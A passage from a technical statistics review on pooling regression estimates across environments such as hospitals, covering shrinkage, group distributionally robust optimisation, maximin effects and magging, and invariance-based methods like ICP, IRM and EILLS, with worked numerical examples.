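With only five hospitals, the loss from having to estimate the shrinkage weight depends on how many variances are estimated. In the running example, ten coefficients share one τ², so S has 40 degrees of freedom. Estimating the weight then raises the expected regret only from 0.093 to 0.099 at τ² = 0.01, and from 0.154 to 0.157 at τ² = 0.05. If every coefficient gets its own variance, each weight depends on four degrees of freedom, and the regrets rise to 0.147 and 0.177. Both still beat separate fits, but at τ² = 0.01 pooling does better. With three environments, the James–Stein formula for a single coefficient would not shrink at all.

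Models with more parameters can be hard to estimate even with far more groups. Davis and Hector analysed how long patients stayed in intensive care at 29 American hospitals, using a regression with seven coefficients. Describing how those coefficients vary together across hospitals takes 28 variances and covariances. They left out empirical Bayes confidence intervals because 29 hospitals were too few to estimate these covariance parameters without further assumptions. A sensible response is to estimate fewer parameters, for example one τ² for all standardised coefficients. The weights will then be somewhat wrong, but the factor-of-two margin above makes that tolerable.

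### Protecting one target environment

Several methods published in 2026 treat one environment as the target and the others as sources. They set the amount of shrinkage based on the observed distance between the target and the sources, without modelling how environments vary.

Wang and Lin (2026), in *Divide-and-shrink*, write the target's separate fit as the pooled fit plus the difference between the two. With normal noise, these two parts are independent. Their method multiplies each part by its own James–Stein factor, which is 1 minus a constant over the part's squared length, or zero if that is negative. Shrinking the difference is partial pooling, while shrinking the pooled fit pulls the whole estimate toward zero, which helps when the true effects are weak. The method needs only coefficients and their covariance matrices, so hospitals don't have to share patient records. It also allows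 a source to have measured fewer inputs than the target.

Wang and Lin proved that, if the estimates are normal with known covariances, the expected error in the target is never larger than that of its separate fit, however different the source is. They also proved that this is not true of a popular alternative, which pools target and source unless a test finds a difference between them. For any test threshold, some true difference makes the result worse than the separate fit. This happens when the difference is moderate, large enough to bias the pooled fit but too small for the test to detect reliably.

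Their main test with realistic data used American birth records from 2015. The target was a logistic regression of infant death on 25 covariates among Southeast Asian mothers, who had about 50,000 births and a death rate of 0.4%. The sources were the much larger groups of Black and White mothers. Over 200 resampled datasets, the scaled error was 3.39 for the target's own fit, 3.01 for the precision-weighted pooled fit and 1.83 for divide-and-shrink. The pooled fit's 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient 25% of the time, compared with 92% for divide-and-shrink. Some of the improvement may come from pulling weak effects toward zero, which would not require a second population.

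When several sources estimate the same coefficients, divide-and-shrink in effect averages the sources and then shrinks the target's estimate toward that average. If two sources resemble the target and two do not, the average may be far from the target, and the method then borrows very little. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the sources one at a time. At each step, its algorithm scores every remaining source by how much it seems likely to reduce the error, moves the current estimate toward the best one, and updates the estimate's covariance matrix. Sources far from the target are still used but barely move the estimate.

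For a single source, the guarantee again resembles Stein's. The method beats the target's separate fit if the noise is spread over enough coefficients, which with uncorrelated, equally noisy coefficients means at least four for the version that they recommend. Beating the pooled fit requires the two environments to differ enough. With noise variance 1, n observations in the target and κn in the source, a sufficient condition is that the squared distance between the true coefficient lists exceeds

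2(1 + κ)(1 + √(d + 1))/(nκ).

For ten coefficients and 50 observations in each environment, this threshold is 0.345, and at any larger squared distance the shrunken fit is certain to beat both the separate and the pooled fit. At smaller distances the pooled fit may do better, as it did in the simulations when all four sources were close to the target, though by at most 0.0034 in mean squared error.

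Jing and colleagues proved that, with several sources, large samples and many coefficients, the sequential method does as well as someone who knew in advance which sources resemble the target. The theorem requires every source to be either much closer to the target than the noise level or much further away, but real sources often fall in between. In one set of simulations, some sources gave precise estimates of the first half of the coefficients and others of the second half. At the most extreme setting, the sequential method's error was 29% to 48% below that of the best competitor, but this design favors it because it weights each coefficient by its precision.

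The test on real data is more informative. Jing and colleagues predicted completion rates at the U.S. Service Schools, a group with only 100 records, using colleges in five regions as sources. Their method's root-mean-square error, averaged over 100 random splits of the target records, was 4.69 percentage points, compared with 5.77 for the separate fit and 8.33 for the pooled fit. Divide-and-shrink had an error of 5.74, only slightly better than the separate fit. The separate fit was a weak baseline, since it had to estimate coefficients for 20 derived inputs from 60 training records.

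### Letting every environment choose its own weight

Davis and Hector want good estimates for all environments at once. Their method gives environment e a weight π_e and computes

(1 − π_e) b̂^e + π_e θ̂,

where the centre θ̂ is itself an average that counts each environment in proportion to its π_e, as well as to its precision. An unusual environment therefore borrows little and also has little influence on the centre. They proved that for any such centre, however badly chosen, some positive amount of borrowing lowers the total error, and that the improvement lasts up to twice the best amount.

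That best amount depends on the true coefficients, so it is usually estimated by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the total error of any given weighting from the data and is right on average. Davis and Hector show that this borrows too much, because the estimated amount has a noisy squared distance in its denominator and the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. In simulations with three groups and four coefficients, weights chosen this way did worse than separate fits in 9.28% of runs. A corrected criterion reduced this to 2.15%. Both lowered the error by only 7% or 8% in the median run.

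This flexibility can increase error. With 15 groups and no heterogeneity, the new method cut the error (multiplied by 100) from 92.2 for separate fits to 28.4, but a simpler penalty that pulls all groups together reached 7.4. The simpler penalty also did better under mild and moderate heterogeneity. Separate weights gave a lower error, 85.7 against 89.3, when three groups were identical and the rest differed widely. Nominal 95% confidence intervals were too narrow in many settings, and in one simulation with 20 groups they covered the truth only 83.8% of the time. Coverage was worst for groups moderately far from the centre, where testing before pooling also fails.

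### Environments that lose and environments without data

Minimising average error can make the fit worse for an unusual environment. Suppose the centre is known exactly and every environment uses the best common c. An environment then does worse than its separate fit if its average squared deviation per coefficient exceeds 2τ² + σ²/n. At τ² = 0.01 in the running example, this limit is 0.04, which corresponds to a deviation of 0.2 on each coefficient. An environment that deviates by 0.3 on all ten coefficients has an expected regret of 0.42, more than double the 0.20 of its separate fit. Such an environment would be very rare if the random-effects model were true, but a children's hospital among adult ones could easily deviate this much.

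The target-based methods' guarantees concern the error of one environment, summed over its coefficients, so an analyst can run them for each environment in turn. Under their assumptions, no environment then does worse in expectation than with its separate fit. Stein's catch now applies to coefficients instead of environments, so a hospital's predictions improve overall, but its estimate of one particular effect may get worse. The guarantee is also only relative to the separate fit, so the environment with the largest error may still have a large one.

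In an environment without labelled data, there is no separate fit to shrink, so the method reduces to the common estimate, with the same expected regrets as before, 0.16 and 0.64 for the two levels of heterogeneity. Shrinkage helps as soon as some labels arrive. With τ² = 0.05 and 20 labelled observations from the sixth environment, that environment's own fit would have an expected regret of 0.50, while the best mixture of that fit and the common estimate has 0.28. The weight on local data then rises smoothly as more arrive, which is consistent with what Londschien and colleagues found in intensive care. Until the first labels arrive, predictions depend entirely on the common estimate, and an average of the observed coefficients is a poor choice for someone who fears that the next environment will resemble the most unusual one.

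## Guarding against the worst training environment

In the three-environment example, the pooled fit (1, 1.5) is closer to the best fit for the majority and does worst in the third environment, where its regret is 1. If nine environments out of ten were like the first and the tenth were like the third, the second pooled coefficient would rise to 1.85 and the regret in the tenth environment would be 1.82.

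Pooling is sensible if future environments will come in the same proportions as the training environments. Often, though, those proportions only reflect who was willing to share data. A dataset with nine teaching hospitals and one rural clinic is poor evidence that nine tenths of future users will be teaching hospitals. A more cautious policy is to choose the predictor that minimizes the largest error over the training environments. This choice depends on which kinds of environment occur in the data, not on how many there are of each.

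### From the worst environment to every mixture

Minimising the largest error over K environments gives a guarantee for every mixture of them, as well as for each environment alone. An example of a mixture is a new hospital that draws a share q₁ of its patients from the population of environment 1, a share q₂ from that of environment 2, and so on, with shares that sum to 1.

1. The error of a predictor b at this hospital is the weighted average q₁R₁(b) + … + q_K R_K(b).
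2. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the error at the new hospital is at most the largest R_e(b).
3. Each training environment is itself a mixture, with a share of 1 for one population and 0 for the rest. The worst mixture is therefore at least as bad as the worst environment.

For every b, the worst error over all mixtures thus equals the worst error over the K environments, so the same predictor minimises both. Machine-learning researchers call minimising this worst error group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

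For regret, the argument needs one more step, which Freni and colleagues supplied. A single predictor must be used for every population in a mixture, so the lowest error it can achieve on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest errors achievable on each population separately. A predictor's regret on the mixture is its error minus this lowest error, so it is at most the weighted average of the predictor's regrets on the K populations. The rest follows as before.

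A mixture of environments differs from an intermediate environment. In a half-and-half mixture of the first and third environments, half of the patients have a second coefficient of 2 and the other half 0.5, whereas in the environment halfway between them, every patient has 1.25. The guarantee extends to intermediate environments if the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, because the squared gap between b and an average of coefficient lists is at most the average of the squared gaps. In the example, this covers every environment with coefficients (1, t) for t between 0.5 and 2. Freni and colleagues show that for raw squared error, rather than regret, the extension can fail when noise levels differ, since an intermediate environment may be noisier than any training environment.

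### Three meanings of "worst"

The worst environment can be the one with the largest squared error, the largest regret or the smallest explained variance, and the choice can change the predictor a great deal. Explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting zero for everyone, with the outcome measured from its mean. *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) introduced the maximin effect, which is the set of coefficients that maximises the smallest explained variance.

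In the example, all three criteria set the first coefficient to 1, which leaves only b₂ to choose. The regret is (b₂ − 2)² in the first two environments and (b₂ − 0.5)² in the third. The maximum regret is smallest at b₂ = 1.25, midway between 0.5 and 2, where both expressions equal 0.5625.

The explained variance is 1 + 4b₂ − b₂² in the first two environments and 1 + b₂ − b₂² in the third. The third environment's value is smaller for any positive b₂ and peaks at b₂ = 0.5. The maximin effect is therefore (1, 0.5), the third environment's coefficients.

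Squared error is regret plus noise variance. With equal noise it gives the same answer as regret, 1.25. If the noise variance in the third environment exceeds that of the others by Δ, the errors balance at

b₂ = 1.25 − Δ/3,

which reaches 0.5 when Δ = 2.25. For any larger Δ, the third environment has the largest error whatever sensible value b₂ takes, so b₂ stays at 0.5 and the first two environments no longer influence the fit. Freni and colleagues give the general condition. The noisiest environment takes over once its noise variance exceeds that of every other environment by at least the mean squared gap between their regression functions, here (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25.

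The table compares the resulting fits, including their regret in two new environments with coefficients (1, t) outside the training range.

| Fit | Regret, environments 1 and 2 | Regret, environment 3 | Smallest explained variance in training | Regret at t = −1 | Regret at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Minimax regret (1, 1.25) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 5.06 | 3.06 |
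| Maximin (1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

Raw squared error is the right criterion if harm depends on the total error, including the unavoidable part. Otherwise it is hard to defend when noise levels differ as much as they did between the intensive-care databases of Londschien and colleagues. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue for regret because it compares the error in each group with the lowest error possible there. They object that explained variance pulls the estimate towards its baseline of zero. The table supports this objection, since the maximin fit has a regret of 2.25 in the two environments where the second input matters most.

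Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose that baseline because in practice people want to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. They also point out that a criterion without it is fragile. Adding a fourth environment with coefficients (1, 20), perhaps one whose outcome was recorded in the wrong units, raises the pooled coefficient to 6.1 and the minimax-regret coefficient to 10.25, but leaves the maximin coefficient at 0.5. Regret is therefore the better criterion if every training environment is genuine, and explained variance is safer if some may not be.

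Regret removes noise exactly only when data are unlimited. The usual estimate of regret subtracts the error of a separate fit to each environment, measured on the same data used for that fit. This error is too small because the fit partly matches the noise. With d inputs, n observations and noise variance σ², even the true coefficients appear to have a regret of about dσ²/n. For ten inputs and 50 observations, this is 0.2 if the noise variance is 1 and 1.8 if it is 9. A small, noisy hospital can therefore still dominate the fit, although less than it would under squared error.

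### The point of the hull nearest zero

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the maximin effect is the point m nearest to the origin in the convex hull of the environments' coefficient vectors. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of these vectors with non-negative weights. In the example, it is the line segment from (1, 0.5) to (1, 2), so m = (1, 0.5).

The proof is short when the inputs are independent and have variance 1. In an environment with coefficients u, a predictor with coefficients b then explains a variance of 2u·b − ‖b‖², where u·b is the sum of the products of corresponding coefficients and ‖b‖² is b·b.

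- Take any u in the hull. Moving from m towards u cannot bring us closer to the origin, because m is already the nearest point. This implies u·m ≥ ‖m‖², so m explains at least ‖m‖² in every environment.
- No other predictor guarantees as much. In an environment with coefficients m, a predictor b explains only ‖m‖² − ‖b − m‖². That environment may be a weighted average of the training environments, but explained variance is linear in u, so b does no better than this in at least one training environment.

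The guaranteed amount is therefore the squared distance from the origin to the hull, 1.25 in the example. For correlated inputs, the theorem holds with the variance of the predictions in place of squared distance.

If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero, and every predictor other than zero does worse than a constant in at least one environment. With one input, this happens whenever the slope is positive in one environment and negative in another. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a maximin effect of zero as a warning that an ordinary regression may be misleading.

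They also state that the method sets effects to zero if their sign can change. This is true with a single input, but with several inputs it can fail for individual coefficients. Suppose two environments have coefficients (3, 1) and (1, −1). The point of their convex hull nearest the origin is (1, −1), so the second input gets a coefficient of −1 even though its effect in the first environment is +1. This predictor explains a variance of 2 in both environments. The predictor (1, 0), which drops the second input, would explain only 1 in the second environment.

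### Exchange rates and annual reports

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the estimator on minute-by-minute prices of twelve financial futures over ten years. They predicted the next minute's return on the Euro–Dollar exchange rate from the returns of all twelve over the previous five minutes, a total of 60 inputs. They trained on two thirds of the data, over half a million observations. A pooled regression worked very well at the start of the training period, then got worse, and did much worse on the test data. For the maximin fit, they split the training period into three equal blocks of consecutive observations and treated each as an environment. This fit performed more evenly over time and did about as well on the test data as in training.

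The comparison plots cumulative gain for one exchange rate and one split of the data, so it illustrates the idea but does not measure how large the benefit usually is. A derivation by Bühlmann and Meinshausen in *Magging* helps explain the benefit. Suppose that one effect is constant and another changes steadily over time, with the trend continuing after training. The maximin fit then has lower test error than the pooled fit exactly when the changing effect is weaker at the end of training than at the start. If a coefficient falls from 2 to 1 during training, the pooled fit uses 1.5 and the maximin fit about 1, which is closer to the later values, all below 1. If it rises from 1 to 2, the fits are the same but later values are above 2, so pooling predicts better. The pooled regression's declining performance suggests that the exchange-rate data resembled the first case, where maximin predicts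 better.

In a second test, Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the volatility of American companies' shares from word counts in their annual reports, using up to 4.3 million inputs. The maximin version of the lasso explained about as much variance on average as the pooled lasso, and the amount differed less from one subset of reports to another.

### Magging

The theorem also leads to a simple algorithm, which Bühlmann and Meinshausen call magging, for "maximin aggregating". It fits each environment separately with any regression method, then chooses non-negative weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1 so that the weighted average of the K predictions has the smallest possible mean square. The final predictor is this weighted average. It resembles the averaged fits of the earlier sections, except that the weights favour small predictions instead of precise ones. In the three-environment example,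 the third fit gets all the weight.

Only the K weights need joint optimisation, so hospitals could fit their own models and share the coefficients and a summary of the inputs. Any weighted average preserves an effect that all environments share, but effects that point in different directions tend to cancel.

Magging's drawback is its sensitivity to noise in the separate fits. Bühlmann and Meinshausen bound the squared distance between the magging estimate and the true maximin effect by six times the largest squared error of any separate fit, plus a term for the error in estimating how the inputs vary. One small hospital with an unstable fit can therefore make the estimate inaccurate, however much data the other hospitals have.

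Magging also has a problem with covariate shift. Freni and colleagues constructed an example with one input x and three environments with slopes 3, −3 and 2. In the first and third, x is positive for 90% of observations. In the second, it is negative for 90%. Any weighted average of the three separate fits is a straight line through zero. The line that minimises the largest mean squared error across the environments is flat, and its largest error is 49. A bent line with slope 2.4 for positive x and −2.4 for negative x has a largest error of only 18.28. Positive values of x come mostly from the first and third environments, so the bent line follows those environments there and the second one elsewhere. Magging can't do this because the weight it gives each fit doesn't change with x.

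The bent line's advantage depends on the relationship between inputs and environments staying the same. If a new environment has slope 3 but x is always negative, the bent line has an error of about 157, compared with 49 for the flat one. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the old populations, but this environment is not such a mixture.

### Confidence intervals and unlabelled target data

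Ordinary standard errors can fail for a maximin estimate, because a small change in the separate fits can move the nearest point of the hull from one corner to another, and the estimate's distribution may then be far from normal. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (Guo, 2024) addresses this by simulation. It perturbs the estimated quantities many times in line with their noise, recomputes the weights each time, forms an interval for each set of weights, and takes the union of these intervals. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the input has a non-zero coefficient in the maximin fit, but it does not prove that the input's effect has the same sign in every environment, as the example with (3, 1) and (1, −1) shows.

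Guo also covers the case where the new environment has supplied inputs but no outcomes. These unlabelled data help because the theorem measures distance from the origin by the variance of the predictions, which depends on the inputs. Suppose the two inputs in the running example have a correlation of −0.8 in the new environment. The predictions of (1, t) then have variance 1 + t² − 1.6t, which is smallest at t = 0.8, so the maximin effect moves from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.8). Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) extended the approach to non-linear models, and Guo and colleagues (2025) extended it to classification. All three versions still assume that the relation between inputs and outcome in the new environment is a weighted average of the relations in the training environments.

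### Random forests that minimise the largest error

Freni and colleagues adapted random forests to worst-case criteria. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their recommended version grows the trees as usual, then chooses new constants for each tree to minimize its largest error over the environments. It has to choose all of a tree's constants together, because the best constant in one region depends on which environment has the largest error, and that depends on the constants in the other regions. The problem is convex, so standard solvers find the optimum.

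In a simulation with three environments and 1,000 observations, an ordinary forest had a largest error of 24.88 and an average error of 12.82. The adjusted forest cut the largest error by a third, to 16.75, and raised the average error by 6%, to 13.65. The lowest possible largest error was 16.58. Two other versions also changed how the trees divide the inputs, choosing all the constants again for every possible division. They lowered the largest error by only about another 1% and took at least 37 times as long.

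Freni and colleagues then compared the method with magging and with group DRO on neural networks, using two to eight environments. When every environment had the same input distribution, the adjusted forest and magging performed about equally well. When the input distributions differed, magging no longer reliably beat an ordinary forest, while the adjusted forest had the smallest worst error throughout. With five identical environments, the adjusted forest matched the ordinary one, but magging did worse because each of its forests was trained on only a fifth of the data. Group DRO had the largest worst error in all three settings.

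These simulations used fresh data from the training environments. Freni and colleagues ran a harder test on California house prices. They divided the 25 largest counties in the 1990 census into five regional groups, trained on four groups and recorded the largest error among the five counties in the remaining group.

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Adjusted forest | Magging | Group DRO, neural network |
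|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The adjusted forest beat the ordinary one in four of the five groups, but by more than 10% only in group III. In group II it was 24% worse. With five counties held out at random instead, it did better in 126 of 200 draws. The draws all come from the same 25 counties, so they are far from 200 independent tests. The theory gives no guarantee for counties that are not mixtures of the training ones. Worst-case training seems to have given a modest improvement on the held-out counties that fails about a third of the time.

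### Neural networks and the data mix of language models

Most applications of group DRO are in classification with neural networks. Training alternates between raising the weights of the groups that currently have the largest errors and adjusting the network to reduce the weighted error. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the approach popular and also identified its main weakness. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so no group has a large training error and reweighting has little effect. They found that the method needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large coefficients or stopping training early, to do well on the worst group in new data.

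Developers of language models have also used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, books or code. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small model with group DRO and used the resulting weights to select the training data for a much larger one. Their criterion resembles regret, because it compares the error on each source with that of a reference model. Without this comparison, text that is inherently hard to predict would get too much weight. *RegMix* (2025) instead trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixes and uses regression to predict which mix is best. It matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation.

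By 2025, group DRO therefore had strong competition as a method for choosing data. It remains a standard comparison in research on robustness. In the 2026 tests by Freni and colleagues, it did worse than an ordinary forest in every group of counties. Forests tend to do well on small tabular datasets like the ones tested, so the result is evidence against the neural network at least as much as against the group DRO criterion.

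### Small shifts around a single source

When data come from only one environment, Wasserstein DRO protects against every distribution within a distance ε of the observed one, because there are no observed differences between environments to guard against. The distance is the smallest root-mean-square change to the inputs and outcomes together that turns one distribution into the other. The usual method minimises the largest squared error over these distributions.

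Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, asked how well this does when the measure of success is regret. For a single outcome, they showed that the best achievable worst-case regret for small ε is approximately

ε² × (1 + ‖β‖² + σ²/λ),

where β is the true coefficient list and λ is the variance of the inputs in the direction in which they vary least. In the third environment of the running example, with noise variance 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.01 × (1 + 1.25 + 1), or about 0.03.

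For larger ε, ordinary least squares can have unlimited regret, because a small change may nearly eliminate the variation in one input and make its coefficient arbitrarily large. Minimising the largest regret gives the best possible rate, meaning that it is within a constant factor of the optimum. So does least squares with a penalty of ε² times the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix. The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch a list of inputs. With one outcome, the penalty is ε²‖b‖², so the method is ridge regression. The usual Wasserstein DRO also attains the best rate with one outcome, but it can fall short when a regression predicts many outcomes at once. In simulations with up to 200 inputs and 200 outcomes, its regret grew with the number of dimensions, while the regret of the other two methods did not. The cause is noise that no predictor can remove, which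 also lets a noisy environment dominate group DRO.

The right ε is unknown in practice, and Nietert and Kuhn found that the ranking of the methods depends on the value supplied. When the value was far too large, least squares did best. This approach is also not a good substitute for data from several environments. In the running example, turning the first environment into the third by changing only the outcomes takes a root-mean-square change of 1.5, more than the standard deviation of either input. A method that allows for shifts of that size in every direction also guards against many environments that resemble neither the first nor the third.

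### Caution and unsampled environments

Critics say that worst-case methods give up too much average performance. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's own example, the coefficients are (1, η), with η spread evenly between −4 and 6. The maximin effect (1, 0) explains a variance of 1 whatever η is. The pooled fit (1, 1) explains 2 on average, but this ranges from 12 when η = 6 to −8 when η = −4, which is much worse than predicting zero. The maximin effect avoids that outcome but explains half as much variance on average, a trade-off that is reasonable in some applications and wasteful in others.

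Bühlmann and Meinshausen argue that the maximin effect is rarely zero when there are many inputs. Even if the environments' coefficient lists point in completely random directions, the probability that the hull misses the origin, making the effect nonzero, is 1 − 2⁻ᵈ for d inputs and d + 1 environments, and one half for 2d environments. With ten inputs, this probability is 99.9% for 11 environments and 50% for 20. But a nonzero effect may still explain little variance. Suppose ten environments have coefficient lists of length 1 at right angles to each other, which is roughly what random directions look like in many dimensions. The nearest point of the hull is then their plain average, and the guaranteed explained variance is a tenth of what each environment's own coefficients would explain.

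The more serious objection is that new environments often fall outside the hull. If a new environment's second coefficient comes from the same continuous distribution as the K sampled ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 values, so it falls outside the observed range with probability 2/(K + 1). That is one half for three environments and about 10% for 20. The problem is far worse when many coefficients vary. In the random-direction example with ten inputs and 20 environments, the hull does not contain even the centre of the distribution half the time.

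Mo and colleagues respond by treating the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups. They derive a guarantee for the worst regret over that population, including unseen groups that the observed ones can approximate. This makes sense for their application, which has data from hundreds of transplant centres, but data from only three hospitals will not approximate many unseen ones.

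The earlier proof gives a partial reply for the maximin effect, because it uses only the inequality u·m ≥ ‖m‖², which also holds for many environments outside the hull. In the running example, m = (1, 0.5) explains a variance of at least 1.25 in any environment (1, t) with t ≥ 0.5, even if t is 3 or 100. Its regret there can be very large, but it never explains less variance than in the third environment. When t is below 0.5, the explained variance is 0.75 + t, which is negative when t is below −0.75. The fit (1, 0) explains a variance of 1 for every t, but maximin selects it only if some training environment has a second coefficient of zero or less.

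## Using only relationships that stay the same everywhere

In the three-environment example, the second input's effect is 2 in two environments and 0.5 in the third, and every combined fit so far gives it a coefficient between 0.5 and 2. Invariance-based methods drop this input because its effect has already changed once and could be almost anything in the next environment. They keep the first input, whose effect has been 1 everywhere. The resulting predictor, (1, 0), has a regret of 4 in each of the first two environments, which is worse than any combined fit considered so far, so it can only be justified by its performance in environments that nobody has sampled.

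### Causes and consequences

The case for using only stable relationships comes from causal inference. A structural causal model describes a system with one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention changes the equations of some variables and leaves the others unchanged. If no intervention changes the outcome's equation, the outcome keeps responding to its direct causes in the same way, however much the inputs change.

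A small model from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, shows what follows for prediction. It has one cause and one consequence of the outcome:

- x₁ has variance ½
- y = x₁ + noise with variance ½
- x₂ = s·y + noise with variance 1

In a medical example, x₁ is exposure to a pollutant, y is the severity of an illness at admission, and x₂ is the amount of physiotherapy that doctors then order, each measured as a deviation from its average. The task is to reconstruct severity from the other two. The number s describes a hospital's policy. Hospital A gives more physiotherapy to sicker patients (s = 1), and hospital B ignores severity (s = 0).

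At hospital A the best linear fit is (0.67, 0.33). Physiotherapy carries information about severity even though it does not cause the illness, and using it lowers the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.33. The table shows how this fit and two others perform under different policies.

| Fit | A (s = 1) | B (s = 0) | New hospital, s = 3 | New hospital, s = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A (0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
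| Pooled (0.91, 0.18) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| Cause only (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error of the cause-only fit is the same for every s. The errors of the other two grow without limit as s becomes more negative.

Fan and colleagues proved a general version. They consider every distribution in which the average outcome is the same linear function of its direct causes, while the other inputs may relate to the outcome in any way. The only other conditions are that neither the outcome's variance given its direct causes nor any input's mean square exceeds some constant σ². Over this class, the causal coefficients have a worst-case error of σ². The worst-case error of any other coefficients is larger by at least σ² times their squared distance from the causal ones.

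Data from a single environment are not enough to identify which inputs are causes. Fan and colleagues showed that any list of coefficients that uses a non-cause is the best predictor under some distribution in a large enough class. A regression on hospital A's records alone would always give (0.67, 0.33). Only a comparison with hospital B, where the best fit is (1, 0), shows that the coefficient on physiotherapy depends on the hospital.

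### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016 Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this comparison into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction (ICP). The standard version works as follows, where a residual is the outcome minus its prediction.

1. Choose a subset of the inputs and regress the outcome on it, using the data from all environments together.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and the same variance in every environment.
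3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep the subsets that pass.
4. Report the inputs that belong to all of the subsets kept.

With tests at the 5% level, the set ICP returns contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. The true set of causes gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment, so it fails the test at most 5% of the time. When it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets cannot contain any variable outside it. This holds no matter how much the environments differ. If they are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, so ICP returns no variables.

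ICP fairly often selects no inputs. In the physiotherapy example, severity has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set passes the test, which makes the intersection empty even though the two policies differ. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) reports that ICP selected no inputs at any significance level from 0.001 to 0.1 on a well-known set of protein measurements from human immune cells.

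The test on pooled residuals can also miss a real difference. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example with y = x₁ + noise and a second input that is a noisy copy of x₁. The variance of x₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the variance of the copying noise is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Regressing y on the copy gives a slope of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The pooled slope is 0.5, and its residuals have the same variance in both environments. ICP therefore accepts the copy alone as well as x₁ alone, and these two sets have no input in common.

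A further drawback for prediction is that the intersection of several invariant sets need not be invariant. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb describe a system in which every invariant set contains either inputs 1 and 2 or inputs 1 and 3. ICP can at best return input 1, which is a true cause, but a regression on input 1 alone changes between environments.

ICP fails in the opposite way on the three-environment example, because no subset of the inputs passes its test. With x₁ alone, the residual is x₂'s contribution plus noise, so its variance exceeds the noise variance by 4 in the first two environments and by 0.25 in the third. Adding x₂ doesn't help, since its coefficient changes between environments. A method needs a weaker notion of invariance to arrive at (1, 0).

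### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 for problems where nobody has measured the causes directly, such as recognising an animal from pixels. IRM learns a representation Φ, which computes features from the raw inputs, and weights w, which turn those features into a prediction. It minimises the total error over the training environments on the condition that, given Φ, the same w is optimal in each of them.

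This condition puts one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version of IRM therefore uses Φ itself to make the prediction, which it multiplies by a number w fixed at 1. For each environment, it adds a penalty equal to the squared derivative of that environment's error with respect to w. For squared error, the penalty is zero when scaling all predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error in any environment.

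That is a weak requirement. In the physiotherapy example, rescaling hospital A's own fit (0.67, 0.33) cannot improve it at A, where it is already the best fit. At hospital B its predictions have variance ⅓ and covariance ⅓ with severity, so the best multiplier is again 1. Its average error over the two hospitals is 0.50, the same as for (1, 0). IRM therefore cannot choose between the two, although at a hospital with s = −3 the error is 3.00 for (0.67, 0.33) and 0.50 for (1, 0). A third training hospital with any other value of s would rule out (0.67, 0.33).

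Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that this problem is general. In their linear classification model, IRM is guaranteed to find the invariant predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor satisfies IRM's condition, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM ranks it higher. For non-linear representations, they constructed predictors that look almost invariant in training but behave like the pooled fit in environments unlike the training ones.

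Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, object that IRM needs at least as many environments as inputs, which would mean 50 hospitals for a record with 50 entries. This requirement comes from letting Φ mix the inputs freely. Two environments can be enough if Φ may only select inputs. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb point out that IRM's condition for squared error then becomes that the best coefficients on the selected inputs are the same in every environment.

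### Environment invariant linear least squares

Fan and colleagues' method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), builds this stricter condition into least squares. For equally sized environments it minimises

average squared error + γ × Σ_j 1{b_j ≠ 0} × average over e of (E_e[(y − b·x) x_j])².

Here E_e is the mean in environment e, b·x is the prediction, and the indicator 1{b_j ≠ 0} is 1 for each input that the predictor uses and 0 for the rest. The inputs have mean zero, so the penalty is zero if the residual is uncorrelated with every input in use within each environment. An unused input may correlate with the residual without adding to the penalty. The error term stops the method from choosing b = 0, which has no penalty because it uses no inputs.

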